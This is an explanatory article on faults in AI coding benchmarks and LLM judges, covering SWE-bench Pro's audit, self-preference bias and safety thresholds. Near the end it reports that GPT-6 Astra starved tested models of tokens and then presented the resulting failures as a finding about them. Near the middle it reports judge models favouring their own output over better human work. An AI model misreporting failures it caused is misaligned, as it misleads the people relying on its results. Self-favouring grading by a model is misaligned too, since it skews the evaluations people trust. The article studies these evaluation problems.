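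The researchers kept a new test only if it passed in the original project. This removes tests based on a misunderstanding of the project, but also tests that expose a real bug in it. For example, if the original function accepts negative prices by mistake, the researchers would discard a test that requires an error, because it would fail, and keep one that requires the function to accept them. A model whose code correctly rejected negative prices would then fail the task, unless the description mentioned the odd behaviour.

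Finally, the researchers tested the original code on all 2,590 tasks, and it passed every one, so each task has at least one solution that its tests accept. This doesn't show that the tests accept other correct solutions or reject wrong ones.

### Graders that favour model-written work

Researchers use language models as judges mainly for qualities that tests can't measure, such as the clarity of a code review. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that a judge may favour code from its own model family because the style is similar to its own.

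The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is stronger evidence of bias than a preference for AI output alone. Many of the tasks involved research, writing or design, so the bias could be larger or smaller when models judge code.

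A preference for model-written work is sometimes justified. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people rated human-written summaries of code below most of the model-written ones. One judge, Code Llama 7B, scored its own summaries 1.14 points higher than the human raters did. The study attributes this to poor judgement, not self-preference, because the model gave similar scores regardless of who wrote the summary. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that control for quality, for example by using tasks with checkable answers. Some still find that judges prefer work from their own model family.

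The measured preference can be small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the win rate that a judge gives its own family minus the average win rate that other judges give that family. The result was 3.80 points for a Gemma judge and 2.63 for a Llama judge. A bias of 3.80 points would raise a 50 per cent win rate to about 54 per cent, enough to change the order of two close models. The study used feedback on stories, so the figures may not apply to code.

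Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Models that judge code also have biases unrelated to who wrote it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared models' verdicts with developers' preferences and found that the order of the two candidates strongly affected the verdicts. Accounting for order changed the measured accuracy of general-purpose models by 8 to 24 per cent, and that of models fine-tuned as judges by 10 to 45 per cent. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders, but this does not correct for a preference for a familiar style.

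### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks from the history of public and private projects, and they are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. The audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

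OpenAI reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In the first, agents based on Codex inspected each project, ran its tests and studied why models had failed. After several passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) to be broken. In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1 per cent of the benchmark) to be broken.

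The estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two results. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements. The audit also found low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, and misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

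The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. An agent may be more likely to overlook a missing test than a strict one, because a strict test causes a visible failure.

The top score of 80.3 per cent corresponds to about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had a strict test or a poor prompt as their main fault. The model may have guessed what the tests required, memorised the original change or benefited from a second fault.

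OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the faults to AI-written material. It points out that people write issues and pull requests for each other, often over long discussions, and write tests to check one particular change. The faults are therefore best treated as a separate source of error, which AI-written material could increase or reduce. An agent might fix an underspecified prompt by writing a complete description, but it could make the tests even stricter if it wrote them from its own solution.

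OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### Scores in safety decisions

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, based partly on how dangerous the model's abilities are. OpenAI says that accurate measurement matters for these decisions and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. It doesn't name any decision that a faulty SWE-bench Pro score changed.

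The direction of an error matters more here than in a ranking. Strict tests and missing requirements make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a company to use too few safeguards. Leaked answers and weak tests have the opposite effect. Suppose a company required extra safeguards for any model that scored 70 per cent. A model that can solve 80 per cent of sound tasks but only 30 per cent of broken ones would score, on a benchmark with 30 per cent broken tasks:

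(0.70 × 80) + (0.30 × 30) = 65

The model would fall below the threshold. With 731 tasks, the sampling error is about 1.8 points, so the usual margin of error would not reveal a 15-point shortfall. Adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce the sampling error without correcting the shortfall.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included results from two tests of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, up from 30.3 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged the concern that exposure to past vulnerabilities could affect such results. A perfect score also cannot show further progress, so decisions about safeguards need other evidence, such as tests of whether the model can find unknown flaws.

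### Human authors, independent tests and real work

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This would avoid old public answers and task descriptions that were never meant to stand alone, but it is expensive, and the developers might use AI themselves. Human checking does not guarantee quality. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that 93 developers helped check the benchmark of that name, with three reviewing each task, yet Epoch estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks had errors. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

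Independent tests would address more of the faults in SWE-bench Pro and PolyCodeEval. The person or model writing them should see the description but not the reference solution. The builders could then run the tests on several correct solutions with different designs, and on versions with deliberate bugs. This would show whether the tests are so strict that they reject correct solutions, or so weak that they accept bugs. It takes more work than running the reference solution once, but much of it is automatic.

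Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three judges each choose the better answer 70 per cent of the time, independently. A majority vote would be right 78 per cent of the time. But if all three favour AI-written work, and each chooses a human answer only 40 per cent of the time when it is the better one, the majority would choose it 35 per cent of the time. Using AI judges from different companies can offset each judge's preference for its own model family, but offsetting a general preference for AI-written work requires human judges.

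Trials on real work avoid many of these problems because people already know what an acceptable result looks like. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes grading models by the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

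In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on this work, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Trials on real work can therefore reveal differences that benchmarks miss. But the October trial had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, and people had to grade them by hand. Such trials are too slow and narrow to replace benchmarks.

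Outside reviews can also find faults before people rely on a score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four. Benchmark builders could make such reviews easier by publishing who or what wrote each task's description, solution and tests.
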